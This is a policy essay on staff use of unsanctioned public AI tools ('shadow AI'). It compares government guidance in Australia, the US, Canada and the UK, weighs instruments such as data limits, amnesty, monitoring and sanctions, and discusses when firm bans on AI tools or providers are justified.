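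On 13 October 2025, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published guidance on public AI tools. The version for agencies, *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, recommends allowing these tools by default for information classified up to OFFICIAL, which excludes sensitive and security-classified material. The version for staff, *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, also forbids entering personal information and advises people to "assume anything you enter into a public generative AI tool could be made public".

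The agency justifies this partly by saying that "restrictive policies drive significant shadow usage outside organisational oversight", but gives no figures. The entry for OECD's *Guidance on Government use of Public Generative AI Tools* (2026) says some staff had been using the tools on personal devices without clear direction. It cites as a sign of progress a survey in which the share of Australian public sector workers using AI in their daily tasks rose from 58% to 70% in a year. That increase does not show that unsanctioned use fell. Some Australian agencies that deliver services to the public still restrict these tools because of privacy concerns.

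In the United States, the rules differ between departments. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026) permits even personal accounts, free or paid, if staff enter no sensitive data. But the policy counts "pre-decisional information" as sensitive, which could cover much of what officials draft, so the permission may be narrower than it looks. The Department of Homeland Security prohibited ChatGPT for most employees in 2025, according to MeriTalk. Canada's advice resembles the Interior Department's. In *Generative AI in your daily work*, the Government of Canada tells public servants: "Never input protected, classified or personal information into public generative AI tools."

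Britain is stricter about routine work. In June 2026, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that officials may use a consumer AI tool for work only if their department has "specifically assured and approved" it. He added that departments provide approved alternatives, which makes such a rule easier to obey. In practice, much depends on the department. The Department for Work and Pensions used to ban ChatGPT, but Civil Service World's *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* quotes newer guidance that staff can use AI tools on its devices "where accessible". Staff still may not use DeepSeek.

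Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advises organisations outside government. Its 2023 guidance, *Shadow IT*, recommends that they "avoid unnecessary lockdowns", respond quickly to requests for new tools, and take a "no-blame approach" to staff who have resorted to unofficial ones. The NCSC gave similar advice about AI in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* quotes David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, as saying that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools".

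The NCSC wants employers to find out why staff use shadow AI and to offer secure alternatives, so ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* is misleading when it describes this advice as a call for a crackdown. The advice is compatible with the minister's rule as long as departments approve tools quickly. Where they don't, the NCSC expects staff to use tools without approval.

### Choosing between policy instruments

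An employer that has decided what to restrict still has to choose how.

| Instrument | Purpose | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits by data type | Keep sensitive data out of outside tools and allow harmless uses | Staff have to judge every prompt |
| Fast approval | Give staff a suitable tool before they find their own | Reviewers' time and more risk of approving something unsafe |
| Training | Teach staff what to enter and how to check answers | Working time and possibly more total use |
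| Amnesty for disclosure | Find mistakes and unapproved tools early | Weaker deterrence |
| Network blocks | Stop use on the employer's devices and network | Lost harmless uses and displacement to phones |
| Monitoring | Detect sensitive data as it leaves | Privacy, trust and the work of following up alerts |
| Sanctions | Deter violations | Less reporting of mistakes and harm to the people punished |

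Governments favour limits by data type, but there is little evidence that these work on their own. Samsung's chip division relied on a warning and had three leaks in under 20 days. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests adding warning screens, upload blockers, and software that detects sensitive data before it is sent. These target harmful uses more precisely than blocking a whole chatbot. However, the detection software has to scan what staff type, so it raises some of the same privacy problems as monitoring.

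Slow approval drives some people to unofficial tools, as it did with John, the engineer who used Cursor. Nobody seems to have tested how much unsanctioned use disappears when approval gets faster. The NCSC suggests giving staff quick access to unusual services in a controlled way and tightening the controls later if necessary. This seems sensible for a chatbot that handles no sensitive data, but less so for an agent, which can do damage before the controls are tightened.

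Required training can delay access to AI tools. Australia's Department of Finance requires staff to complete a course before they use AI tools, which could tempt someone with a deadline to skip both the course and the approved tool. In the Danish survey, training was associated with more AI use, but the survey didn't measure whether that use was safer.

An amnesty could make staff more willing to admit mistakes, though the evidence for this is still indirect. The NCSC warns that if an employer punishes people for shadow IT, "their peers will be reluctant to tell you about their own unsanctioned practices". Earlier Australian guidance, described in Global Government Forum's *Australia issues guidance on how public servants can use AI in government*, asked agencies to give staff a way to report exceptions to the rules. An employer could promise not to punish anyone who reports a mistake within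 a few days, but keep penalties for people who conceal one. This would preserve some deterrence and give people a reason to come forward while the employer can still act.

Network blocks appeared to work at one of the 27 Australian infrastructure organisations, but that organisation could have missed use on phones. For personal browsing, Glassman and colleagues found that asking people to confirm they wanted to continue worked better than blocking sites. An employer could try such a confirmation message first where a mistake would do little harm.

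Monitoring can catch sensitive uploads even by people with permission to use a tool. In summer 2025, the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had a temporary exception from the ban on ChatGPT. Politico reported, according to MeriTalk, that the director uploaded sensitive but unclassified material, which set off several automated warnings. The same upload from a personal phone presumably would not have triggered them. The agency said the director's use of ChatGPT was limited and had security controls in place.

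Staff may resent monitoring, and in the study by Jiang and colleagues the resentment lasted longer than the effect on their behaviour. More people can also see the records than staff expect. McMaster notes that prompts written for official duties may be subject to freedom of information requests. Employers can reduce these problems by keeping records only of suspected violations and promising not to use them to judge anyone's performance.

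ICML's sanctions removed frequent violators of its no-AI policy but also disrupted peer review. Agarwal and colleagues found that 51 of the 506 reviewers who broke the policy had used AI in more than half their reviews, and the conference removed all 51 from its reviewer pool. It also deleted every review in which it had detected a violation, so some papers needed new reviewers. The organisers expected some of the people whose own papers they had rejected to stop responding, which would affect more authors. It is too early to tell whether the penalties will deter violations in later years.

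Punishment is easier to justify when people had another way to do the work. The NCSC advises against punishing people, but it has in mind staff who feel forced to use unofficial tools. ICML did punish reviewers, though no reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one.

### Governments and AI companies

A hospital can buy its doctors another tool, but a government can't easily do that for a whole population, and a provider that refuses to serve a country usually has no substitute to offer there. The effects of their restrictions depend on what else people can get. Blocking one chatbot among many leaves people with alternatives, but blocking all the good ones may send them to resellers.

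The deterred share can also be the wrong measure of success. Italy blocked ChatGPT to enforce privacy law, and the safeguards OpenAI added in response also protected people who had got around the block. Such pressure works only if the provider wants the market enough to change its product, so regulators have less influence over companies that earn little in their country.

How much partial compliance helps national security depends on the restriction's aim. TechRadar's *Shadow AI* reports that several government agencies in the United States and Europe have banned DeepSeek internally. If the aim is to keep official data away from a foreign company, every employee who obeys helps, and a government can enforce the ban on its own devices. If a provider wants to keep a powerful model from a hostile military, deterring millions of ordinary users achieves very little, because the military may need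 only one well-funded team with a reseller's account. The block could still slow that team down if it needs more access than resellers can reliably supply.

Providers should also count the harm to people they turn away. Those people may end up using a reseller that swaps the model or reads their prompts, and the provider will probably never hear about it. Instead of refusing access, providers could sometimes offer a limited version, such as a chatbot without agent functions.

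Unlike employers and governments, providers can control how the tool behaves. In Xu and Malkin's test, Anthropic's Claude completed none of the surveys that asked people not to use AI. If more agents complied with such requests, schools and employers could enforce their own rules more easily, though people could still switch to an agent that doesn't comply.

### When a firm ban is the better choice

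The case for a firm ban is strongest when the substitute is less dangerous. For example, an employer can stop staff from installing unapproved agents on its computers. Staff who switch to a chatbot on their phones can still leak a document, but the chatbot can't delete a shared folder or run commands on the company's network. Switching then reduces the harm per use, as it did when Sri Lanka banned the most toxic pesticides. Banning cheap resellers makes sense for the same reason if developers already have official access.

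A ban is also justified when AI would defeat the purpose of the task, as in an exam or a study of how people write. Agarwal and colleagues report that about half of the respondents to ICML's survey said that as authors they would require reviewers to work without AI, so giving reviewers an approved chatbot would not satisfy these respondents.

A ban on AI tools that employees only partly follow does little to protect a single valuable secret, so an employer may have to store the data on computers with no internet connection and keep personal phones out of the room. These measures would be excessive for a marketing department but may be reasonable for protecting a chip design or a military plan.

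A short ban can make sense while an employer assesses a new tool, especially if few people use it yet. A ban is harder to defend once staff depend on the tool and other employers have found a safe way to provide it. Eastern Eye reports that some regional health bodies in England ban AI in general practice outright while others support it. Unless the risks differ that much between regions, a body with a ban should find out what its neighbours have approved and whether its own doctors have stopped using AI.
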